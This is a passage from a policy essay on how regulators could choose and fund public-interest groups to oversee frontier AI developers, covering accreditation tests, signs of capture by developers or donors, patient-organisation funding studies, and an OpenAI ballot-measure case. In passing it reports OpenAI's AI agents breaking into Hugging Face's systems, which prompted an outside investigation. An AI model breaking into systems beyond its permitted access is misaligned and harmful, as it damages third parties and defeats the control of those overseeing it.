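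The same complaint would apply to a seat in overseeing a frontier developer, even if the group only helped to enforce existing rules. A reasonable remedy would be to combine the two procedures. The regulator could negotiate with the developer and the chosen group, then publish an outline of the proposed settlement and allow a few weeks for comments. Excluded groups could point out a weak term or question why the chosen group had accepted it, which would also give a challenger evidence for the next contest. The delay would be a problem if a dangerous model were already in use, so the regulator would need power to order urgent measures first.

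### Testing for members and support

Ayres and Braithwaite insist on a democratic constitution because there can be no contest for leadership if nobody can vote the leaders out. They knew that a few insiders often end up running organisations that are democratic on paper, and that most people have no time to follow every public body that affects them. Their compromise was to let a small number of active members keep watch, with enough information to alert the rest.

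However, a written constitution is easy to produce. Candidate A, which has no voting members, could enrol fifty supporters and hold an election with one name on the ballot. A selector should ask whether the last election was a real contest, whether members have ever removed a leader, and whether members receive reports on what their representatives agreed to.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that politicians would like their rule of moving the seat from a shrinking group to a growing one, since favouring the group with the most supporters is usually good politics. But the rule can be very slow to discipline the group in the seat. Suppose B has 400,000 members and shrinks by 5 percent a year, while C has 40,000 and grows by 20 percent a year. C overtakes B only in the tenth year. By then, a developer that releases a model every four months has released about thirty.

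Judging groups by growth alone would be faster but easier to abuse. If D had grown from 300 members to 3,000 in a year, it would beat both larger groups. Frightening claims about AI might also attract more members than careful ones, so a contest for growth could favor zealous groups. It would be safer to require a minimum number of members and treat a steady fall in support as a reason to reopen the competition, but not automatically give the seat to the fastest-growing group.

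Popular support is only a rough guide to competence. The size of B's membership is weak evidence of whether B can tell a sound test for biological misuse from a poor one.

### Admitting every group that passes

Under accreditation, the legislature publishes its tests and any group that meets them gets the right to act, so nobody has to choose one group over the others. Three existing laws use tests of this kind, although none gives a group all three rights of tripartism.

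The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which lets approved consumer organisations sue businesses, has the most detailed test. An organisation that wants to sue in another member state must be a nonprofit that has worked publicly for consumers for at least twelve months. It must be free from the influence of anyone, especially a business, with an economic interest in the lawsuit. It must also have procedures for handling conflicts between its funders and consumers, and publish its general sources of income. Governments must review the organisations they approve at least every five years and withdraw approval from any that no longer qualify.

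The directive also bars a case against a competitor of whoever is funding it. This would stop D's backer from funding a lawsuit against the developer that D oversees, though a general donation to D would be harder to deal with. A has the opposite problem, because its donor would prefer that nobody sued the developer. Tests for funders who want a lawsuit could miss one who wants to prevent it, so A's procedures for conflicts of interest would matter a great deal.

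Under the UK's Online Safety Act, some organisations can make a "super-complaint" to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about serious harm from online services. An organisation must represent users or the public and be able to act independently of the companies that Ofcom regulates. It must show that it qualifies when it complains, as there is no standing list to join. A complaint about a single service is admissible only if Ofcom considers the complaint particularly important or thinks that it affects an especially large number of people. This rule would be awkward for a group set up only to watch one developer.

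The EU's Digital Services Act creates "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content online platforms must handle with priority. A national regulator approves applicants that have the right expertise, are independent of platforms, and report accurately and objectively. If a platform shows that a flagger has sent many inaccurate or badly supported reports, the regulator can suspend the flagger while it investigates, and can then revoke its status. A similar rule would discourage a zealous group from making weak accusations against an AI developer. But it would also let a rich company tie up a small critic in investigations, so the regulator should have to find a serious pattern of errors before it suspends a group.

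None of the three laws requires an organisation to have voting members. They mainly require independence and, to varying degrees, expertise, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite cared more about whether supporters could remove the leaders. A might do well under the trusted-flagger test because it has a large technical staff and its donor is a shareholder in a company rather than a company itself, although Ayres and Braithwaite would reject it.

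The test for the EU's scientific panel on AI is stricter, though it applies to individuals. Applicants had to be independent of AI providers and have a doctorate or equivalent experience, according to the European Commission's call for candidates. Under the detailed terms (European Commission, 2025), they also had to declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. They have to update the declaration when something changes, and the Commission publishes the declarations of those it selects, so rivals and journalists can check for anything the selector may have missed.

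Every test is a barrier to entry, and contestability is supposed to keep those barriers low. A modest requirement, such as twelve months of public work, would exclude a front organisation set up for one case. Requiring ten years of experience with frontier AI would exclude nearly everyone except former employees of the developers.

### How the EU chose its advisory forum

Applicants compete openly for seats on the AI Act's advisory forum, and an official body selects among them. The European Commission accepted applications from July to 14 September 2025. It wanted applicants with AI expertise and a strong track record, according to MLex's *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum to guide implementation* (2025). Fewer than one in four applicants were selected.

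The rules govern the mix of members more than their individual merits. The Commission had to balance commercial with non-commercial interests and smaller companies with larger ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In its announcement, the Commission said it also aimed for gender and geographic balance and a range of specialisms. Not all members have to be independent of AI companies, because the forum includes industry by design.

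The slow selection was a barrier for small groups. In April 2026, seven months after the call closed, the signatories of the letter that Statewatch published complained that the AI Office had not given them enough information about the process or the timetable, despite several requests. They pointed out that organisations with uncertain funding need predictable dates to reserve money and staff. Meanwhile, officials discussed changes to the AI Act in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives, according to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*. A large company can lobby in other ways while it waits nine months for a decision, but a small charity may have to assign its only AI specialist to other work.

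There is some evidence that the Commission did not choose only groups friendly to it. ECNL, which coordinated the letter, and the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which signed it, both have members on the forum. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that on 16 November 2026 the members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs. The Center's deputy director represents non-commercial views, and an executive of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial ones. But the forum can only give advice, so the Commission risked little by admitting critics. A regulator would be more tempted to choose a friendly group if that group could challenge its decisions in court.

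### The four candidates under each rule

If the seat goes to the group with the most voting members, B wins easily. It still wins if the selector counts members in proportion to the share of the budget that each group spends on frontier AI, which gives B 20,000, C 10,000 and D 3,000. Published tests give different results, and the wording of a limit on outside income turns out to matter a great deal:

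| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has voting members | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Can employ five specialists | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| At most 20% of income from the developer it would oversee | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| At most 20% of income from frontier developers | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| At most 20% of income from any source with a stake in a developer | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

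The most obvious limit, which covers only money from the developer under review, excludes none of the groups. A limit on money from all frontier developers excludes D, which is backed by a rival developer, but not A, whose donor is a shareholder. Only the broadest wording excludes both A and D and leaves B and C. It is also the hardest to apply, because many foundations and pension funds own shares in technology companies, and the selector would have to decide how large a holding counts as a stake.

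Under accreditation, B and C could both take part. In the enforcement game, two groups were enough to stop the firm from cheating but still left it a reason to comply. If looser tests admitted all four groups, the developer would lose more than it gained even from efficient capture, so it would have no reason to cooperate with any of them. Accreditation therefore needs demanding tests, or a limit on how many accredited groups can enforce the law against the same developer.

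A could still qualify later if it recruited members, let them elect its leaders, and accepted no more than $1.2 million from its donor. Adding that amount to its $4.8 million of other income would give it a budget of $6 million and meet the 20 percent limit exactly. If 90 percent of that budget went to frontier AI, A could still employ 21 specialists, more than B and C together, so they would face a rival that already had the staff to take over from either of them. D could not recover in the same way, because it would have $375,000 left, enough for one specialist.

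## How a chosen group is captured and how it shows

The consumer federation (B) and the civil-liberties group (C) meet even the strictest of these limits on outside income. But the limits test a group only when it applies for the seat, and the developer then has years to influence it. Besides money, the developer can offer access to its models, jobs or a joint campaign. Some of the pressure on a group also comes from parties other than the developer.

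### How a developer can win over a group

Grants rarely come with instructions, but they pay salaries, and the group's leaders know they will have to ask for the money again. Suppose the developer gives B $3 million a year for work on AI. That is only about a tenth of B's income, well within a 20 percent limit. But added to the $1.5 million a year B currently spends on frontier AI, it would pay for two-thirds of the team that oversees the developer. A selector should therefore check the team's budget as well as the group's total income, and watch whether the team becomes less critical as the renewal date approaches.

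A developer can use access to influence a group that takes no money from it. The law may entitle the group to the regulator's evidence, but the group may also want early use of a new model or time with the developer's engineers. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Such an invitation gives outsiders evidence they could not get otherwise, but the developer decides whom to invite next time. It would be a bad sign if a group let the developer edit its findings, or if the developer invited back only gentle critics.

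The prospect of a job can also influence a negotiator, and the developer may not have to make an offer. A negotiator who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now. One negotiator leaving to join the developer is little evidence of capture, because people who understand frontier models have few places to work. It would be more worrying if the developer hired negotiators who had settled with it and never those who had sued.

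A joint campaign gives the developer the benefit of the group's good name, and the group access to the developer's money and political contacts, so each has a reason not to embarrass the other. A selector can judge such a campaign by comparing the joint proposal with what each side wanted beforehand, and by checking whether the group still criticises the developer on other subjects.

A firm can also found a group that looks like a citizens' movement, which is called astroturfing. *Re: Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) suggests that getting almost all of its income from one industry is an indirect sign that a group was founded this way. This sign is not conclusive, because an independent group may have failed to find other donors. Better evidence would be that the firm's lawyers registered the group, or that the group first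 appeared when the firm needed support for a bill.

### Outside interests can make a group softer or harsher

Ayres and Braithwaite also worry about capture by "fourth interests", meaning parties other than the regulator, the firm and the group's own members. Their example is a trade unionist under the influence of a left-wing party, who leads members into struggles meant to raise their political consciousness. The members end up worse off than if the union had cooperated with the employer. Some activists also use their group to get into politics. Such capture makes a group harsher towards the firm.

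The enforcement game shows how little outside influence this takes. As before, a well-informed group with a degree of capture of 0.4 chooses correctly, because it values punishment at 6 and leaving the firm alone at 8 or 4, depending on whether the firm complies or cheats. Now suppose it gives a weight of β to an outsider's payoff and 1 − β to its own:

- **A rival developer** gets 10 if the group punishes the firm and 0 if it doesn't. The group will punish even a complying firm once 6(1 − β) + 10β is greater than 8(1 − β), which happens when β exceeds 1/6.
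- **A donor who owns shares in the firm** gets 10 if the group leaves the firm alone and 0 if it doesn't. The group will tolerate a cheat once 4(1 − β) + 10β is greater than 6(1 − β), which also happens when β exceeds 1/6.

With these numbers, an outsider needs only a sixth of the group's attention to make its judgement too lenient or too harsh. Capture that makes the group too harsh is harder to notice because it looks like commitment. The new association (D), which depends on a rival developer, might impress a selector with its energy. The selector should check how D treats its backer when the backer does the same things D criticises other developers for.

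### What surveys of patient organisations found

Industry funding of public-interest groups has been measured best in medicine. Patient organisations support people with a particular disease, and many also advise officials on which drugs to approve or pay for. Drug and device companies fund a large share of these organisations.

KFF Health News' *Patient Advocacy Groups Rake In Donations From Pharma* reports on a study by Matthew McCoy and his co-authors of 104 of the largest American patient advocacy groups. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* describes another team's survey of the leaders of a random sample of groups, most of them much smaller. There are also two systematic reviews, *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) and *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives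 and the health industry*.

| Evidence | Sample | Share with industry funding |
|---|---|---|
| McCoy's study, 2017 | 104 large US groups | At least 83% |
| Survey of leaders, 2017 | 289 US groups, of 439 approached | 67% |
| Review by Fabbri and colleagues | 15 studies that measured funding | 20% to 83%, depending on the study |
| The other systematic review | 20 studies of organisations | Median of 62% in questionnaires and 75% in website surveys |

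In the survey of leaders, only 12 percent of the groups with industry funding got more than half their income from it, so taking industry money does not always mean depending on it. But some important groups depend on it almost completely. The International Alliance of Patients' Organizations, whose members include hundreds of other groups, got 98 percent of its funding from industry in 2022, according to *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*. A peak council that dependent on industry would be a risky choice to fill a seat, even if its member groups were independent.

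Of the 104 large groups, 37 also had at least one industry executive on the board, and in 12 of those 37 the executive held a leadership position, according to Penn Medicine's *Widespread conflicts of interest*. Only 12 of the 104 had published a policy on conflicts of interest.

Fabbri and colleagues combined four studies covering 642 industry-funded groups and found that only 27 percent disclosed the funding on their websites. Those studies date from 2008 to 2012, so disclosure may have improved since. When groups spoke to government agencies, disclosure seemed to depend on the agency's rules. The disclosure rate was 91 percent at meetings of the US Food and Drug Administration and zero in a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention consultation on opioids. A website that mentions no corporate donors is therefore weak evidence that a group has none.

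### Whether the money changes positions

Only four of the 26 studies that Fabbri and colleagues reviewed compared groups' funding with their positions. Each of the four concerned an issue on which the sponsors' interests conflicted with those of patients or the public.

| Issue | Groups with industry money | Groups without it |
|---|---|---|
| EU proposal to give companies a larger role in informing patients | 6 of 6 in favour | 0 of 5 in favour |
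| US guideline to reduce harm from opioids | 4 of 9 in favour | 15 of 17 in favour |
| US proposal to cut the cost of some Medicare drugs | 110 of the 147 groups opposed to it had industry money | No comparison |
| Harms of breast screening mentioned on websites | 3.7 of 17 on average | 10 of 17 on average |

The first two results are unlikely to be due to chance. If funding had nothing to do with a group's position, a split as complete as the European one would occur once in 462 times, and a gap at least as wide as the one over opioids about once in 35. The difference on breast screening, among only 16 groups, was not statistically significant. The Medicare figure is the least informative, because opponents may have been no more likely than other groups to take industry money. Three-quarters of them had it, compared with at least 83 percent of the large groups in McCoy's study.

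The European groups also didn't support everything that might have pleased their sponsors. For example, 17 percent of the funded groups favoured broadcast advertising of drugs, compared with 20 percent of the others. Fabbri and colleagues rate the evidence on groups' positions as very low quality and point out that companies may have chosen to fund groups that already agreed with them.

That could make a large difference. Suppose 50 groups favour a company's position and 50 oppose it, and the company funds 40 of its supporters and 10 of its opponents. Even if the money changes nobody's mind, 80 percent of the funded groups will agree with the company, compared with 20 percent of the rest.

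Such choices can still distort a public debate. If a grant doubles the attention a group gets, the company's supporters in this example go from 50 to 60 percent of all the attention. The effect on who gets a single seat could be larger. A developer could fund the friendliest candidate group for years before the legislature chose anyone, and that group would then have the most staff and the longest record. It would look like the most committed candidate, and it could sincerely say that it had never changed its views for money.

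Some evidence suggests that companies do choose in this way. Australian researchers examined $34.5 million that drug companies gave to 230 patient organisations between 2013 and 2016. Most went to groups for conditions such as cancer, arthritis and multiple sclerosis, and the biggest sponsors tended to have drugs under consideration for the conditions those groups covered, according to the limbic's *Patient groups may be influenced by pharma funding*. *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK* (Gentilini and Parvanova, 2023) similarly matched payments from 74 companies with the drugs each one sold or was developing. A regulator could compare a developer's grants with the decisions the developer was waiting for.

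To show that money changed a group's position, researchers need evidence from before and after the grant, and from similar groups that received nothing. Suppose a funded group's complaints about a developer fall from six a year to two, while those of unfunded groups fall from six to five. Improved behaviour by the developer might explain a fall of one, but the other three need a different explanation, which may be the funder's influence. All 26 studies in the review looked at groups at a single point in time, so none could make this comparison.

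In the survey of leaders, only 22 people, or 8 percent, said they felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests. Even if all 22 led groups with industry money, they would be 13 percent of the leaders of such groups. But people may not notice a gradual change in their own views, or may not want to admit it. The studies of patient organisations therefore justify suspicion of a group that takes a developer's money, but they don't establish how often such money changes what a group does.

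### OpenAI and the California ballot measure

The clearest recent AI example of a joint campaign involves OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety in media and technology. In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored a California bill that would have required companies to make sure companion chatbots were safe before offering them to minors. OpenAI's lobbyists and technology industry groups opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. In the group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, its founder, James Steyer, blamed industry pressure for the veto.

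OpenAI and Common Sense Media then planned rival ballot measures. CalMatters (2026) explained that OpenAI's mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on children using certain AI systems. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

Common Sense Media (2026) says that it wrote the joint measure and welcomed OpenAI's support because competing measures would have confused voters. The measure would have required age checks and independent safety audits, and banned advertising aimed at children. In a later letter to Newsom supporting a similar bill, OpenAI (2026) said that it had shown "leadership" on the measure. Critics thought the measure protected the company. In March the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections were too narrow and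 that it limited families' ability to sue. Two other groups said it would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media may have reached an ordinary compromise. OpenAI accepted audits that went well beyond its own proposal, and Common Sense Media accepted terms that other advocates thought too weak. *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), from another child-safety group, Fairplay, was still accusing OpenAI of "half-measures" in April, so advocates in general had not stopped criticising the company. A selector who suspected capture would need to count how often Common Sense Media criticised OpenAI before and after January 2026, and how often it criticised other chatbot companies in the same months.

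The evidence is more troubling for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which promoted the campaign. The San Francisco Standard found that a number of people involved in the coalition did not know OpenAI was paying for it. The newspaper described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. The coalition did not name OpenAI on its website or in its messages to child-safety groups. Futurism reports that lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition. At least two groups withdrew after learning about the money, according to Wikiwand's entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo by publication.

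However, OpenAI had not hidden its role from the state. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), an official filing that it signed on 22 January, gives the committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked up the committee could have found this, but a busy charity answering an email probably wouldn't look. Disclosure in a public register is therefore a poor substitute for telling potential supporters directly who sponsors a group.

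The ballot drive was put on hold after Common Sense Media met opposing groups in February, and the organisations turned to the Legislature. On 31 August the Legislature passed SB 1119, which requires companies to determine users' ages and undergo independent audits. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak to Newsom about the legislation the week before. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, but a developer's support doesn't show that a law is weak. OpenAI may have expected some law to pass and preferred one it could accept.

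### Money for research on children's safety

In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on AI and children. OpenAI says in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* that the researchers will keep control of their conclusions and that the findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. These terms rule out the crudest kind of influence, in which a sponsor buries a result it dislikes.

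The terms still allow subtler kinds of influence. The money is for tools to measure the risks and opportunities of AI for children, and what researchers choose to measure can affect which harms regulators notice. The terms also don't guarantee that a team with awkward results will get another grant. Still, the pledge alone is not evidence of capture. A better test would be whether, in a few years, the network has published anything that hurt OpenAI and whether OpenAI has kept paying.

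### Subpoenas and the claim that a rival paid

A developer can also pressure a group without giving it anything. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competitor, xAI. As part of that case, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure, including The Midas Project and Encode, one of the organisations behind SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics and imply that Musk was behind them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding, and that this raised fair questions about who was backing it. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

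OpenAI's question was reasonable in principle, because a rival's money can make a group harsher. But a group could object to the restructuring for its own reasons, so agreeing with Musk doesn't show that he paid for its opinion. How a group treats its supposed backer is better evidence. The Midas Project had criticised xAI in May 2025 for missing its own deadline to publish a safety framework, which would be odd for a group that Musk controlled.

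Whatever OpenAI's motive, a small group has to spend time and pay legal fees to respond to a subpoena, and the subpoena may frighten donors who want to stay anonymous. If a group stops criticising a developer soon after receiving one, a selector should ask whether the developer has improved or the group has become afraid.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Many safety groups take no money from AI developers but rely on donors who own shares in those companies. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large foundation. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny.

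Part of that condition has now been met. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. The money is for charity in general, and only some of it is likely to go to AI safety.

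The safety research nonprofit (A), for example, receives $7.2 million a year from a donor who owns shares in the developer. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. If A's donor then cut gifts by 80 percent too, A would lose almost $5.8 million a year, nearly half its budget.

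One complaint about a safety test is unlikely to cause a crash like that, so A has little direct financial reason to stay silent. The greater danger is that its leaders avoid upsetting the donor, which they may do even before any money arrives. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, but nonprofits are already preparing for the donations. To catch this, a selector should start the "before" period when a group first hoped for the money, not when it received the first payment.

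A donor with a fortune in Anthropic shares might also make a group softer on Anthropic and harsher on OpenAI. But people don't always share the interests of the company that made them rich. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, for example, that OpenAI employees directed political donations to the side Anthropic favoured. The source of a donation is a reason to look more closely at a group, but it doesn't show what the donor wants.

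### When the guardian and the firm share directors

OpenAI is an example of a guardian overlapping with the firm it oversees. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company and has a duty to put its charitable mission first. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The critics say that OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to have one more director who wasn't on the company's board within a year, and that Christiano's appointment met this condition.

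The critics rate OpenAI poorly, but the state describes the agreement more favourably. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office says it investigated for a year and a half and won concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use its charitable assets properly and give priority to safety. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could meet every condition on its board while the nine shared directors still had enough votes to overrule the other two.

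One advantage of the overlap is that the Foundation's directors know what the company knows, while an outside group would need legal rights to get the same information. But the usual signs of capture are useless here, because there is no grant to trace and no earlier, independent position to compare with the present one. The best available evidence of independence would be a decision by the Foundation that stopped the company from doing something profitable. The Foundation is not a public-interest group in the tripartite sense, but it could fund one, so a limit on such a group's income from developers should count the Foundation's grants as OpenAI's money.

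### Telling capture from honest agreement

A group may agree with a developer because the developer is right or has changed its mind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed. A group that had always wanted a stronger law would then have agreed with OpenAI without changing its own position.

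One warning sign is seldom enough to show that a group has been captured. Suppose developers have captured 20 of the 100 groups they have ties with. If 60 percent of the captured groups and 15 percent of the honest ones drop a complaint without explanation, 12 groups of each kind will show this sign, so a group that shows it is as likely to be honest as captured. If a second, unrelated sign appears at the same rates, about seven captured groups and two honest ones will show both, and a group with both signs has an 80 percent chance of being captured. A second sign adds less if it is related to the first. A group that campaigns with a developer will probably also criticise it less often, so those two signs together should count for little more than one.

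A selector can use this checklist both before giving a group the seat and while the group holds it:

| What to check | Points towards capture | Points towards honest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Positions before and after funding | The group moved towards the developer once it received or expected money, access or jobs | The group held the same view before, or can point to new evidence that changed its mind |
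| Who moved | Only the group gave ground | The developer came closer to the group's earlier position |
| Complaints dropped | The group gave no reason, and the problem remains | The group published its reason, and the developer fixed the problem |
| Silence on one developer only | The group criticises other developers for the same conduct | The group treats similar conduct alike, including by its donors' companies |
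| Harshness towards one developer only | The group attacks its backer's rival even when the rival complies | The group has said publicly when that developer kept a promise |
| Views of similar groups | Groups without ties to the developer still object | Groups without ties have reached the same conclusion |
| Openness about ties | Members and allies learned of the tie from a journalist | The group told them before asking for their support |
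| Costly independence | The group has never opposed the developer on anything that mattered to it | The group has opposed the developer or donor at some cost to itself |

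## Safeguards on money, staff and removal

The group may let a dangerous model through before any warning sign of capture appears. A legislature can make capture less likely by deciding in advance who will pay the group, what ties its staff may have to developers, and who can remove it. Funding comes first, because the group can't use its rights without money for lawyers and technical staff.

### Rights that nobody can afford to use

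Ayres and Braithwaite planned their hardest test of tripartism in nursing homes. At the time, staff in American homes physically restrained 38 percent of residents, mostly by tying them into chairs. Under the proposal, the residents of each home would elect a council. Its representative would have much the same rights as an elected safety representative in a factory, and could bring a lawyer or other adviser to the meeting that closes an inspection.

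If a home promises to stop serving cold food, its residents will know at the next meal whether it has, while an inspector may not be back for a year. But residents who depend on the home's staff for that meal are unlikely to sue. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that expecting them to use their rights without legal support would be "a triumph of hope over experience", so they wanted the state to pay advocacy groups to provide lawyers who would act on the councils' instructions.

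That was a prediction, and John Braithwaite kept studying nursing homes for years afterwards. In *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), he, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite compared regulation in Australia, Britain and the United States. They concluded that gaming and ritualism were bigger obstacles to better care than open defiance of inspectors. In ritualism, a home goes through the required motions without achieving their purpose. A residents' council could easily become part of this if the home held monthly meetings and kept perfect minutes without fixing problems such as cold food. A frontier developer could do much the same by inviting a public-interest group to every meeting and sending it thousands of pages that it has no staff to read.

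A right's effectiveness depends on leverage as well as money. The US Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which aimed to reduce discrimination against minority borrowers, lets local groups examine a bank's lending record and challenge it. Regulators consider the record when the bank applies to merge or open a branch, so the bank has good reason to settle. The Roosevelt Institute (2016) reports that these challenges were surprisingly powerful, and that banks negotiated lending programmes with the groups. A public-interest group would have similar leverage over a frontier developer if the developer needed approval for each release, though the group would still need people who could tell which releases to challenge.

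### Levies and grants

In the invented example, the consumer federation (B) and the civil-liberties group (C) each need five specialists. At $250,000 per specialist, the two groups need $2.5 million a year in total. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but if it paid the groups directly, it could also threaten to stop.

A levy makes the payment compulsory. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $500,000 a year into a fund. The fund's trustees would give each group a fixed sum for its whole term, and no developer could choose who received the money or hold it back. *Drain the Swamp to Save the Swamp* (Doole and Stephens, 2025) makes a related proposal for environmental regulation in New Zealand, which is to tax regulated companies to pay for independent research as a defence against companies that shape the evidence to create doubt.

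ARI's plan for private verifiers would have the regulator run the fund, but a public-interest group also has to challenge the regulator, and a captured regulator could punish it by paying late. Separate trustees would be safer, especially if the law fixed the sum so that they couldn't bargain with it. The levy also shouldn't be a percentage of the developers' revenue, because the groups would then have more to spend whenever the developers sold more, and would lose money if a dangerous model stayed off the market. The legislature would have to exempt the levy from its limits on the groups' income from developers.

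A group with secure funding gets paid whether or not it works hard. This is less of a problem for B and C, which would still depend on their members for most of their income. A group funded entirely by the levy would have little reason to listen to anyone.

Public grants are simpler, but politicians can take them away. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, part of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, paid for local boards on which poor residents sat beside officials and businesspeople. By 1968 more than 1,600 boards covered two-thirds of the counties in the United States. The programme helped residents to organise against local officials and businesses, who fought back. By 1974, according to the Roosevelt Institute, the most active programmes had lost most of their funding. A group that needs a new grant every year has to consider the risk of upsetting the people who vote on the grant.

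The US Federal Trade Commission tried a narrower kind of grant after the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 let it pay the legal and expert costs of people who took part in its rulemaking. They had to represent an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation, and be unable to afford the costs themselves. The commission could spend up to $1 million a year, with no more than a quarter going to businesses that the proposed rule would regulate or to their representatives. Much of the money went to consumer organisations. Businesses and their allies in Congress complained that the commission was paying groups that already agreed with its staff. Congress tightened the limits in 1980 and repealed the scheme in 1994.

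The complaint was reasonable even if every recipient deserved the money, because the commission was choosing whom to pay for comments on its own proposals. In frontier AI, the opposite bias could easily arise, because a regulator that wanted to avoid conflict could pay the groups least likely to challenge it.

### Paying for useful contributions

California's Public Utilities Commission, which sets the rates of private electricity, gas and water companies, lets groups that represent customers claim their legal and expert costs at the end of a case. A group must show that taking part without compensation would have caused it significant financial hardship. It must also have made a "substantial contribution", meaning that the commission adopted at least part of one of its arguments or recommendations. The company pays the claim and recovers the money through its customers' bills. The Utility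 Reform Network, a consumer group, regularly claims its costs this way.

This method rewards good arguments without requiring anyone to pick a winner beforehand. In AI oversight, it could also pay a rival group that noticed something the group holding the seat had missed. That would lower challengers' cost of preparing and so make the seat more contestable.

But payment by results is risky for a small group. Suppose a case costs $200,000 and a group recovers its costs in 60 percent of cases. It will lose an average of $80,000 per case, and even when it succeeds it has to pay its staff for months before the money arrives. The commission also decides whether the group helped to improve the commission's decision, so a captured commission could reject every argument and then refuse to pay because none had made a difference.

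The method also pays a group to object, so a group that depended on awards would have a financial reason to be zealous. If B spent three months reading a developer's test results and concluded that the developer had kept its promises, it could not claim an award because it would have made no successful argument. It would be better to cover routine monitoring from the levy, use awards as a supplement, and let a judge decide who gets them.

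Caps and disclosure are still needed with either source, because a group may have other donors. A cap should apply to the team that oversees the developer as well as to the group's whole budget. Doole and Stephens recommend disclosure obligations for research and advocacy funding, and these should cover the developer's allies as well as its critics. However, disclosure will deter some donors, who will give only anonymously.

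### Consumer advocates in insurance regulation

Daniel Schwarcz's *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* examines how two kinds of paid advocate have fared in American insurance regulation: independent consumer representatives and government offices that speak for consumers. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* summarises his conditions for success, which are that the representatives have a common purpose and focus and that consumer organisations have legitimacy and expertise.

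The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators work together, pays some consumer advocates to attend its meetings. It named 18 funded and 10 unfunded representatives for 2012, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Fifteen of the 18 had served the year before, so regulators and advocates had time to get to know each other.

However, funding did not guarantee a place in every discussion. In 2008 Birny Birnbaum, who ran the Center for Economic Justice in Texas, complained that no consumer organisation was on the participant list for a meeting on the future of state insurance regulation (PropertyCasualty360, *Consumer Rep Demands Role in NAIC Regulation*, 2008). By January 2010 he was giving up his funded position because insurers had far greater resources. PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010) describes him as one of the more outspoken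 advocates. If a seat offers too little money and influence, the strictest critics may be the first to leave, without anyone having to remove them.

Regulators' money can also create a conflict of interest. In Insurance Journal's *Consumer Advisors See Pros and Cons to Internet* (2009), one advocate promised to support commissioners who wanted to keep regulation with the states rather than move it to the federal government. She may well have thought this was best for consumers, but state regulators were paying for the programme, so advocates who depended on it had a reason not to oppose them on that question. According to the article, one representative came from a group with industry support, which was unusual in the programme.

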